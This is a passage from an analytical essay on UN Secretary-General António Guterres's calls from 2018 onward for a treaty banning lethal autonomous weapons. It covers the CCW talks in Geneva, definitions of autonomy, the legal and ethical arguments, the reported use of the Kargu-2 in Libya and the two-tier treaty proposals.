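# António Guterres's call to ban autonomous weapons, 2018–2026

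## Autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and the Secretary-General's powers

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, became Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) in January 2017. Since November 2018 he has called for a treaty banning weapons that can kill people without a human choosing the target. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", while the diplomats who have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Armed forces have used some autonomous weapons for years, so anyone drafting a ban must first decide which weapons it covers. A ban also needs the consent of the governments that own or want these weapons, which a Secretary-General can request but not compel.

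### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses much the same definition. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar signals, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon may know the profile well, but not which object will match it, or exactly when and where. The process does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine that explodes under a footstep works on the same principle, and the ICRC counts it as a rudimentary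 autonomous weapon.

A remotely piloted drone usually falls outside the ICRC's definition because a person chooses the specific target shortly before the strike. The operator watches video from the aircraft, picks out a vehicle, judges whether it is a lawful target and releases a missile. The aircraft may fly itself to the area, and the missile may steer itself towards the vehicle the operator has marked, but these functions do not make the weapon autonomous under the definition.

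Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun that serves as a last defence against missiles. The crew makes its main decision in advance, when it switches the gun to automatic mode and accepts that it will fire at anything that approaches like a missile. The radar then detects an object, the software classifies it and the gun fires. An operator watches and can break off the engagement, though an incoming missile may leave only seconds to do so. The risk of hitting the wrong target is lower at sea, because few civilians are nearby and little else flies like an anti-ship missile.

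A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, then dives onto a target. Many models send video to an operator who picks the target, much as with a piloted drone. In an autonomous mode, the crew instead chooses a target profile, such as the emissions of an air-defence radar, sets an area and a flight time, and launches the munition. It circles until its sensors detect a match, then dives. The launch is the last decision a human has to make, and it may come long before the strike. In that time, the enemy may move the radar next to a hospital. An operator may still be able to call off the munition, but only if it has a data link.

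Governments have never agreed on how to define lethal autonomous weapon systems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted that there was still no generally accepted definition after several years of expert talks. SIPRI reported that at the first meeting, in 2014, France and the United States thought it too early to write one. The definition would determine which weapons a ban covers, so a navy that relies on automatic guns has good reason to want one that excludes them.

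### Distinction, proportionality and blame

No general treaty covers autonomous weapons, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to any other weapon. The duty of distinction requires fighters to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are also protected. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage.

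The ICRC's examples show why distinction is hard to put into a target profile. A soldier laying down a rifle to raise both hands may look the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. A white flag is also ambiguous, because some governments treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A military submarine is easy to tell from a merchant ship by its sonar signature, but a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed looks the same as one in which a family is fleeing.

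Proportionality depends even more on the moment. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage while an enemy column is about to cross it and almost none a week later, and the number of civilians on the bridge changes by the minute. A drone operator can weigh these things just before firing. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might carry out, wherever and for as long as it is active. The ICRC concludes that nobody can do this without strict limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians. It has campaigned for a treaty since 2021, so it is not neutral on this point, and it acknowledges that states disagree about how many of these limits existing law already requires.

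Critics also argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, because it may be unclear who answers for an error. In the ICRC's view, the human who launches an attack, not the machine, makes the decision in the legal sense and remains accountable for judging it lawful. But a court generally has to find a guilty state of mind to convict someone of a war crime, and a commander who activated a tested weapon in good faith may not have had one. The programmer may have written the target profile years earlier, with a different war in mind. If the software keeps learning after activation, perhaps nobody could have foreseen the strike.

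The ICRC argues that a commander who uses a weapon without sufficiently understanding its effects already breaks the rule against indiscriminate attacks, so ignorance is no excuse. The state whose forces used the weapon also remains responsible under international law, whether or not any individual is punished. But state responsibility normally leads to reparations rather than prison sentences, so it will not satisfy those who want a person to stand trial.

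### A framework treaty and its consensus rule

Governments have held most of their talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that entered into force in 1983. The main text sets out how states join, amend and leave the treaty, and separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

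The ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004) reproduces the treaty's articles on joining and on adding protocols. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and may decline the others. Any party may propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary (the official who keeps its records and notifies its members), passes the proposal on to the parties and must convene a conference if a majority of them, and at least eighteen, agree.

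In practice, the CCW's meetings work by consensus, although that text might suggest majority voting. A decision passes only if no state party objects, whether it is to open talks, settle the wording of a mandate (the instruction that fixes what the talks may cover and aim at) or adopt a protocol. A government can thus block a protocol that it would have been free not to join. The Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* contrasts this with the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, and describes a single country's ability to block decisions as clearly important to the states that took the subject to the CCW.

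The consensus rule has an advantage. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the CCW, as do India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea. Rules that all of them had accepted would have a fair chance of reaching the armed forces most likely to use autonomous weapons. But the talks can move only as fast as the least willing state allows.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the CCW parties adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. No army had yet used one in battle, and UNODA cites the protocol as an example of a preemptive ban. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) recorded no confirmed use of blinding lasers. The ICRC attributes this success to the fact that no one had fielded the weapon, which allowed states to comply fully.

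The ban on blinding lasers is a doubtful precedent for autonomous weapons. Protocol IV covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and it leaves armies free to use lasers against equipment. Engineers can build autonomy into guns, missiles, mines and aircraft, and armed forces already depend on some of these weapons.

The CCW did much worse with landmines. Its 1980 protocol restricted them, and the parties met from 1995 to May 1996 to strengthen it. More than 40 states wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but the parties needed consensus and agreed only to amend the protocol. The amended version banned undetectable mines and required most others to self-destruct or deactivate unless an army fenced and guarded the minefield.

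*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes how the dissatisfied states then negotiated a treaty. Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria circulated a draft within weeks. In December 1996 the General Assembly urged states to pursue a binding agreement, by 157 votes to none with 10 abstentions. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, and only states that had already endorsed the goal of a ban could vote. The United States sought an exception for Korea but did not get it. In December 1997, 121 governments signed the treaty.

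The United States, Russia and China did not join the landmine treaty. Maslen and Herby, who took part in the Oslo conference for the ICRC, point out that no major treaty of humanitarian law has had every state's support at the start, and that most states have respected the older bans anyway. The ICRC credits the landmine treaty with a vast fall in the number of victims, but concedes that mines have not been completely eliminated because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons face the same choice between a forum where the major powers can block them and one that those powers may ignore.

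### From informal meetings to the Group of Governmental Experts

Autonomous weapons came up at the UN in the spring of 2013, in a report to the Human Rights Council by Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Six months later the CCW parties agreed to discuss them. *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) describes the negotiations over the mandate, which used the phrase "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, also without success, but no party blocked the decision. The phrase is still in use, and it can be used to argue that the talks do not cover older weapons, such as ship's guns that navies have had for decades. France, Mexico and Pakistan were already asking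 in 2013 who would be accountable.

The French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel chaired the first informal meeting, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported in *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* that the main common ground was the idea that people must keep "meaningful human control" over decisions to attack. There was less agreement on what the phrase meant. Germany's Michael Biontino chaired two more informal meetings in April 2015 and April 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, counted 87 states at the 2014 meeting, 90 in 2015 and 94 in 2016, which it considered unusually many for an informal gathering.

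These meetings could produce little beyond a report in the chair's own name. In December 2016 the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at a Review Conference, which is normally held every five years to examine the treaty and can order new work. All CCW parties can attend the GGE, as can other states, international organisations and campaigners. According to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", which stopped short of negotiating a treaty.

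The Review Conference had planned ten days of GGE meetings in 2017, with the opening date dependent on funding, but the group met for only five, in November, under Amandeep Singh Gill of India. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* lists among its conclusions that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them. Two further sessions in April and August 2018 produced ten guiding principles but no mandate to negotiate.

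### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

*Chapter XV* of the UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer". The Secretary-General reports every year to the General Assembly, carries out tasks that UN bodies assign, and may alert the Security Council to anything that could threaten international peace. Governments may not give the Secretary-General instructions. According to the UN's *The Role of the Secretary-General*, the holder is also expected to speak for the organisation's values, even when member states disagree, and to use "good offices", meaning public or private mediation.

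A Secretary-General can make speeches, publish reports, propose a treaty and a date for it, and invite governments to talk, but has no vote in the General Assembly, the Security Council or the CCW, and cannot make law or order states to negotiate. As depositary of the CCW, the Secretary-General can convene a conference on a new protocol only after a party has proposed one and a majority has agreed. The office is also constrained politically, because the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto. Those five can also block decisions in the CCW.

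Boutros Boutros-Ghali, Secretary-General from 1992 to 1996, had tested what the office could do to get a weapon banned. In April 1996, with the landmine talks still under way, he sent the CCW Review Conference a message, which the UN published as *'We must eliminate land-mines once and for all', says Secretary-General* (1996). The conference closed without a ban. That July, in a message to a mine-clearance meeting in Denmark, he called for a total ban on the production, sale and use of landmines, and in October he backed Axworthy's proposal as soon as it was made public. By then, one government supported the idea and was willing to host the signing, and another was about to supply a draft.

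## The Lisbon speech, the Geneva message and the reaction, 2018–2019

When Guterres spoke at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in 2017, he did not mention autonomous weapons. He called for a ban there a year later. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General’s Remarks at Web Summit Lisbon* (2017), he said it would be "stupid" to try to stop innovation and naive to expect traditional regulation to keep up with it. He worried about drivers losing their jobs and about genetic engineers producing monsters.

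### The phrase before Lisbon

On 24 May 2018 Guterres launched a disarmament agenda at the University of Geneva. *Our world is going backwards*, from UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reproduces the speech. He spoke of new weapon technologies with "dangerous and repugnant applications", said that human beings must always control the use of force, and offered to help governments draw up new measures, "including legally binding arrangements". UNA-UK took this as backing for a prohibition, which goes further than his words, since a treaty could guarantee human control by restricting autonomous weapons without banning them. In the agenda, he offered to support either political or legally binding arrangements.

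The United Nations' *Agenda for Disarmament* also contains half of the later phrase. It reports other people's moral concerns about giving machines "the discretion and power to end human life".

In his *Address to the General Assembly* (2018), which opened the annual debate on 25 September, Guterres said that weapons able to select and attack a target on their own could trigger new arms races. He called the idea of machines with "the discretion and power" to kill people "morally repugnant". He welcomed the ten possible guiding principles that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had produced in August and said that more work was needed, but he did not ask for a ban. In the Lisbon speech about six weeks later, he added "politically unacceptable" and demanded a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018) also counts this as his first demand for one.

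### What he said in Lisbon

Guterres, an engineer by training, spent much of his speech on 5 November 2018 praising technology. He then raised three concerns. The first was jobs, where he expected huge unemployment and wanted new safety nets. The second was hate speech, censorship and election manipulation on the internet. The third was human agency, which included four sentences on weapons. The UN press office nonetheless took its headline from those four sentences, publishing the text as *Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*.

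He said machines that select and destroy targets by themselves would make it harder to avoid escalation and to guarantee respect for humanitarian and human rights law on the battlefield. He did not explain either concern, but the agenda gives reasons for both. It says a government may resort to force more readily if it can fight without risking its own soldiers, and may retaliate against the wrong party if it cannot tell who launched an attack. It also says machines are still far from making the judgements that distinction and proportionality require.

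His closing remarks fit poorly with his demand for a ban. He said international law is necessary in some areas, but that these are "limited". In most areas, he said, technology moves so fast that by the time governments have negotiated, ratified and implemented a convention, "everything is already very different". He preferred to offer the UN as a platform where companies, scientists and governments could agree on codes of conduct. His complaint about conventions applied to weapons at least as well as to social media, because governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without even agreeing to negotiate.

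Six days later, at the Paris Peace Forum, he made the weapons an explicit exception. In *World Leaders ‘Cannot Be Sleepwalkers’ about Climate Change, Rising Nationalism* (2018), he called on states to ban them and to accept "less stringent forms of regulation in other areas". He still did not explain why a treaty could keep pace with weapons if it could not keep pace with other technologies. One possible answer is that a ban on killing without a human decision need not name any particular technology, so it would become outdated more slowly than a rule about, say, a type of sensor.

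### No qualifier, "control" and "involvement"

Guterres changed his wording from one occasion to the next, and the changes affect which weapons a ban would cover. In Lisbon he condemned machines with "the power and the discretion to take human lives". The phrase includes no condition about human involvement, so read literally it would cover such a machine even if a person supervised it. A ship's gun in automatic mode might qualify even with an operator watching, because it could fire on a manned aircraft that it had classified as a missile. But "discretion" is vague. A landmine can kill but makes no choice, and a navy could argue that its gun also merely follows rules.

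That same day he told Axel Bugge of Reuters that the world should avoid machines that take lives "on their own without human control". Under this wording, the ban probably would not cover the ship's gun, since the operator can stop it, but probably would cover a loitering munition without a data link. Much depends on what counts as control. If choosing the target profile, the area and the flight time is enough, the ban would not cover the munition either. If a person must judge each target, the ban could cover even the supervised gun.

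In his message of March 2019 he changed the qualifier to "without human involvement", which on a literal reading is the narrowest of the three. People are involved in every weapon, since engineers write the target profile, officers test the system and a crew launches it. A diagram by the chair in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) traces this involvement from political direction and research through to assessment after use. A government could point to any of these stages and call its weapon lawful. Guterres presumably meant involvement in choosing and striking the target. His tweet about the message, included in UN News' *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN chief* (2019), supports this reading because it adds the words "select targets".

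In Paris in November 2019, Guterres used broader wording than he had there a year earlier. Wareham and Kantack (2020), in *Report on Activities*, quote him as saying "We must ban all autonomous weapons" and condemning machines that kill "without human intervention". That is close to the ICRC's definition, and "all" would include naval guns built to shoot down missiles. His earlier description, of a system that targets and attacks human beings, would exclude those guns.

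He defined none of these terms in the speeches, and the variations seem to reflect drafting choices more than policy. But governments disagreed about this point, and each could find a version that suited it. He only later asked for prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest.

### The message to Geneva

The GGE opened its first session of 2019 on 25 March. Michael Møller, head of the UN's Geneva office, read a message from the Secretary-General, which the UN published as *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*. Guterres repeated that international law should prohibit such machines and said this was the prevailing view across the world. He knew of "no State or armed force" in favour of fully autonomous weapons empowered to take human life.

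The claim was defensible but generous. The Carnegie Council reports that at an early round of the CCW talks no state said it was pursuing fully autonomous weapons. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans ever to acquire them. Israel and the United States explicitly left that option open, and a government that does not favour a weapon may still be unwilling to give it up by treaty.

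Guterres then praised the guiding principles for drawing "an important line in the sand". He quoted the second of the ten, that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under other principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and designers should guard against hacking and theft by terrorists. They also include warnings against anthropomorphising the technology and hampering its peaceful uses. The experts affirmed all ten "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

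None of the principles prohibits anything. Even the one Guterres quoted requires only that a human be responsible for the use of a weapon, and does not require a human to choose its targets. A commander who launches a loitering munition and accepts responsibility for whatever it hits has complied. Guterres read a good deal into this when he described it as a step towards a norm against machines that kill.

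Guterres noted that some of the experts wanted new law, while others preferred political measures or guidelines. He asked them to narrow these differences and find "the most effective way forward", which he thought possible within a framework such as the CCW. He told them that the weapons should be illegal, but he did not ask them to negotiate a treaty to ban them. This modest request was perhaps realistic, since any one party could block negotiations.

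ICT4Peace (2019), a foundation that observed the week's session, could name only one concrete advance, which was that the "Possible Guiding Principles" had become the "Guiding Principles".

### Campaigners, the press and governments

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been urging Guterres to call for a ban since he took office, and it welcomed his call. Several governments told the campaign that they saw a need to heed him. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, reminded delegates of his appeal at the closing session of the March 2019 meeting. In the same address, *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), she told them that the campaign's faith in the forum was "rapidly dissipating", although Guterres had just expressed confidence in it.

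Reuters led its report from Lisbon with autonomous weapons, while UN News' *‘Warp speed’ technology must be ‘force for good’* (2018) took its headline from Guterres's broader theme.

The governments whose consent mattered most already opposed a treaty. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018), France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected treaty negotiations in April 2018, while 26 states wanted a ban. In its account of the November meeting, the campaign listed Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as unable to support a new treaty in any forum. Russia told the General Assembly that autumn that the whole issue was "extremely premature and speculative".

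Germany's foreign minister urged the Assembly to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons", but German officials then explained that the government was not pursuing a ban for now. Together with France, it wanted a political declaration on human control. China had joined the list of states calling for a ban in April 2018, but it wanted to ban only the use of the weapons, which would leave it free to develop and produce them. Elsa Kania, an American analyst quoted in The Washington Times (2018), thought that China might be deliberately ambiguous to keep its options open.

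In the year after Lisbon, El Salvador, Morocco, Jordan and Namibia endorsed a ban, bringing the campaign's count to 30 states. None of the four is a major military power, and the campaign's lists contain no evidence that Guterres persuaded them.

### What the parties decided

Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed that the CCW negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control. When the parties met in November 2018, less than three weeks after the Lisbon speech, Russia blocked the consensus needed for negotiations, according to *Arms Control Today*. Russia also got the 2019 talks cut from ten days to seven, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Handful of Countries* (2018).

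In August 2019 the experts added an eleventh principle, that interaction between humans and machines, at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure compliance with the law. "Interaction" is a weaker requirement than "control", which most governments wanted. At the March session the United States and Russia had objected to "control" as subjective, according to ICT4Peace.

Guterres renewed his call in Paris on 11 November 2019, and the CCW parties met two days later. They endorsed the eleven principles, but LeGrone reports in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* that they could not agree to start work on a legal instrument. They gave the GGE ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. Its new mandate was to make recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework". Everyone could accept this mandate,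 probably because it was so broad, but Brehm (2019), writing for the British disarmament group Article 36, objected that it left room for initiatives pointing in radically different directions.

### Is it repugnant?

Guterres asserted that such machines are morally repugnant but did not argue for it, so others had to make the case. His two reasons, the risks of escalation and of violations of the law, do not show that the machines are repugnant, since a nuclear missile can also escalate a war and a badly trained soldier can also break the law.

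Human Rights Watch (2018), a leading member of the campaign, treated the revulsion itself as evidence. In April 2018 it asked CCW delegates to keep this feeling "at the front of your mind" during technical discussions, and argued that ethical concerns outweigh all others. It also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of armed conflict under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no treaty does. If the clause applies here, widespread disgust has some legal weight. But a ban also needs reasons, because people can be disgusted by something harmless or get used to something terrible.

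One such reason is human dignity. Thomas Hajnoczi, an Austrian ambassador, told The New York Times that "You're delegating the decision to kill to a machine", which has no moral judgement or mercy. A soldier can see that an enemy is a person and may hold fire even when the law permits a shot, which a machine matching a heat signature to a profile cannot do. On this view, the way the victim dies is wrong even if the machine hits only lawful targets. An artillery shell does not recognise anyone either, though, and the gunner may never see the people it kills. A defender of the argument can answer that the gunner at least chose the place and the moment. But the crew of a loitering munition also chooses a place and a time, only less exactly, and it is not obvious how inexact that choice must be before the killing becomes repugnant.

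The other reason is the accountability gap, the risk that nobody can be punished for an unlawful strike. Both sides can cite the guiding principle that Guterres praised. Campaigners infer from it that a weapon should be illegal if no human can fairly be held responsible for what it does, while their opponents infer that a human is always responsible, so there is no gap to close. The principle is a statement of what should be the case, not evidence that a court would convict anyone.

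### Fewer dead civilians

The hardest argument for supporters of a ban to answer is that machines may spare civilians. At the March 2019 session, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia argued that autonomous weapons could sometimes comply with the law better than people do. A machine does not shoot out of panic or revenge, and it can wait because nobody dies if the enemy fires first. The disarmament agenda concedes that technology may make some weapons more accurate and reduce harm to bystanders, but it distinguishes accuracy from judgement, since a precise missile can still hit the wrong truck.

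Palmer Luckey, co-founder of Anduril, an American company that sells autonomous weapons, restated the case for them on CBS television in 2025. He said the choice was "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", not between smart weapons and no weapons (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). His commercial interest does not make him wrong, but he leaves out smart weapons for which a person chooses the target, as the operator of an armed drone does. Most campaigners would accept those. His comparison is stronger when this option is unavailable, for example when the enemy has jammed the link to the operator.

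Common Dreams, a progressive news site, responds to him by citing Israel's use of AI to generate targets in Gaza, which an Israeli intelligence source said put quantity before quality. This is good evidence that more advanced technology does not by itself protect civilians. It is weaker evidence against autonomous weapons, because officers ordered those strikes, and if anything it suggests that human approval can also be a poor safeguard.

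Nobody in 2018 or 2019 had battlefield data that could settle the matter, and better data would not persuade everyone. If a machine halved civilian deaths, anyone who based the case for a ban on dignity alone would have to accept the extra deaths that came with keeping a human in charge. Saying that ethical concerns outweigh all others comes close to accepting them too.

### Enough law, or nothing to ban

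A second reply is that existing law suffices. The United States and the United Kingdom said there was no empirical evidence that it fell short. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons for legality. Supporters of a treaty point out that each government reviews its own weapons. Governments also disagree about which limits on time and area the law already imposes.

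The third reply starts from Guterres's own claim that no state or armed force wants fully autonomous weapons. If that is true, a ban on them may prohibit nothing that states have or want. The definitions that delegations proposed in 2018 show how this could happen. One described a system that understands "higher level intent" and chooses its own course of action, and another described a weapon that continues learning after launch. Governments could ban both and keep everything they owned or planned to buy. Finland argued that there should be no ban until states had agreed on what they were banning. ICT4Peace added that even a well-drafted ban would be hard to verify, because autonomy can't be seen from the outside and software is easy to change. A ban might also push development "into the shadows".

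Campaigners answer that the best time to ban a weapon is before armies depend on it, as happened with blinding lasers. They also doubt the claim that nobody wants autonomous weapons. Wareham told the experts in March 2019 that the states opposing a treaty were the same ones investing heavily in weapons with less and less human control. A ban can also target a specific kind of weapon. On behalf of nearly 4,000 researchers, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave the CCW the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. Its definition excludes cruise missiles, and drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

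## From a call for a ban to a treaty deadline, 2020–2025

In March 2021, a UN panel listed autonomous weapons among those in use in the Libyan civil war. This made it harder for Russia to dismiss them as speculative, as it could in 2018.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN Security Council (2021) published a 548-page report by the Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country. The two paragraphs that made news describe the months after March 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed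 to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The panel held Turkey responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of the embargo. It also reported that such weapons harassed retreating soldiers and could strike without a data link. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 ever chose and attacked a person on its own. The phrase "programmed to attack" describes only what the weapon could do, and the panel wrote in the same passage that the targets were "remotely engaged", which may mean an operator was involved.

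The panel also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, includes an article by James Vincent of The Verge. Vincent stressed how little the panel's report proved, but he took its phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops. In the report, the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

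Vincent asked two specialists about it. Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine learning selected the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London said that the Kargu-2 can operate autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so, and that howitzers and missiles in the same fighting make it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. Kallenborn added that a Kargu-2 attacking autonomously looks exactly like one flown by a person. So better witnesses might not have settled the question, and inspectors enforcing a treaty would have the same problem.

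Even if confirmed, the attack in Libya would not have been the first by an autonomous weapon. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar it detects. The new feature in Libya would have been software that recognises people. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) said that the attack, "if confirmed", was probably the first known case of a machine-learning weapon being used to kill. Nobody had confirmed it by December, when a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News, *U.N. chief urges action on 'killer robots' as Geneva talks open*, cited the report as one reason for the growing pressure on negotiators.

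### The Review Conference of December 2021

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met for twenty days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, to prepare recommendations for the Review Conference. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun reports that the chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed a political declaration and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far, while Austria, Brazil and others wanted it to go further. Russia rejected the whole plan and asked the parties to renew the 2019 mandate. The group agreed on only a few paragraphs, including one stating that it had considered various proposals and reached no consensus.

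In a message to the opening of the conference on 13 December, Guterres asked for an ambitious plan "to establish restrictions on the use of certain types of autonomous weapons", according to JURIST's *UN chief calls for action against autonomous weapons* (2021). This was a much smaller request than the ban he had demanded in Lisbon, since it covered only some weapons, and only their use. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) paraphrased him as wanting work to "prohibit" weapons that choose targets and kill people without human interference, which is closer to his earlier speeches than to the sentence JURIST quoted.

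The conference only told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and gave it ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Sixteen states, including Germany, Italy, Brazil and South Africa, complained in a joint statement that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". Bruun already wondered whether treaty supporters would look for another forum.

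### A deadline and two tiers

Guterres first set a deadline in July 2023, in his *New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper for member states. He repeated that machines able to take lives without human involvement are "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable", and recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. He gave no reason there for the date, but the next Review Conference was due that year, and his second term would end at the close of the year.

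The instrument would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. This approach had gained support in the GGE during 2021, after France and Germany proposed separating "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons. Several delegations doubted that anyone could legally distinguish between degrees of autonomy, and many preferred to regulate how armed forces use a weapon. The two-tier approach appeals to governments that already own autonomous weapons, because they can support a prohibition without giving up all of theirs.

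Guterres worded the prohibited tier narrowly. It covers lethal systems that "function without human control or oversight" and that nobody can use in line with humanitarian law. Read literally, this wording bans a weapon only if it meets both conditions, so a machine that killed without any human control but hit only lawful targets would be regulated instead. Weapons that nobody can use lawfully are already illegal, so on this reading the ban would add clarity and a formal pledge but outlaw very little that the law now permits. In the paragraph just before the recommendation, Guterres condemned every machine that kills without human involvement, and he did not explain how to reconcile that with the narrower ban.

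### The joint call of October 2023

On 5 October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly appealed to political leaders to launch treaty negotiations and conclude them by 2026. They argued that new rules were necessary because governments can disagree about what existing law requires of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the timeframe "bold", which was reasonable after nine years of talks without negotiations. The ICRC's *Joint call* (2023) contains the fullest statement of what Guterres wanted in a treaty.

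Their main specific prohibition covers weapons that "function in such a way that their effects cannot be predicted". They gave machine learning as an example, describing it as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself" and calling its control of autonomous weapons "an unacceptably dangerous proposition". The description is loose, because engineers usually train such software before deployment and can then freeze it, so a weapon need not rewrite its software during use. But frozen software can still misread a scene unlike those in its training data. Kallenborn cited a study in which changing a single pixel led a vision system to a radically different conclusion. The appeal leaves open the harder question of how much testing would make such a weapon predictable enough. If no amount would be enough, the ban covers every autonomous weapon that relies on machine learning, including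 one that can recognise only tanks.

For all other autonomous weapons, Guterres and Spoljaric wanted limits on the types of target, the scale of force, and where, when and for how long armed forces use the weapons. They also wanted to require that people be able to supervise the weapons effectively, intervene in time and switch them off.

The appeal is less clear about weapons that target people. It calls the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross", but the only category of weapons it proposes to ban is unpredictable ones. In an August 2021 statement to the GGE, which Rešlová reprints, the ICRC had asked for a separate prohibition on autonomous weapons that apply force directly to persons, however predictable they are. According to Bruun, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned the legal basis for limits of this kind. The law of war allows soldiers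 to attack enemy soldiers, so a ban on using a particular kind of machine to do so needs a basis beyond the existing rules.

### A quadcopter and a ship's gun

A crew might release a quadcopter over a town to find and attack enemy fighters. Its software was trained on photographs to recognize fighters, and nobody can say beforehand how it will classify a farmer carrying a spade. The crew doesn't know whom the quadcopter will attack, or where. The joint call would prohibit this weapon because its effects are unpredictable. The ICRC would prohibit it for that reason and also because it targets people.

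A warship's close-in gun would be permitted, since its crew already uses it against a narrow type of target, with few civilians nearby and an operator watching. A treaty would make these practices mandatory, so a captain could not, for instance, leave the gun in automatic mode while anchored off a busy airport. The ICRC told the GGE in 2021 that its proposals were in line with current military practice, which should make them easy for navies to accept.

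The Lisbon wording drew no such distinction and could also have covered the gun. Under the two-tier approach, much of the dispute moves to the weapons in between. A Harpy has a predictable type of target, but after nine hours in the air it may find the radar parked beside a school. Regulators could permit it for twenty minutes over open desert and forbid it over a city. Governments that agree on two tiers may still disagree about each of these limits.

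### The General Assembly votes

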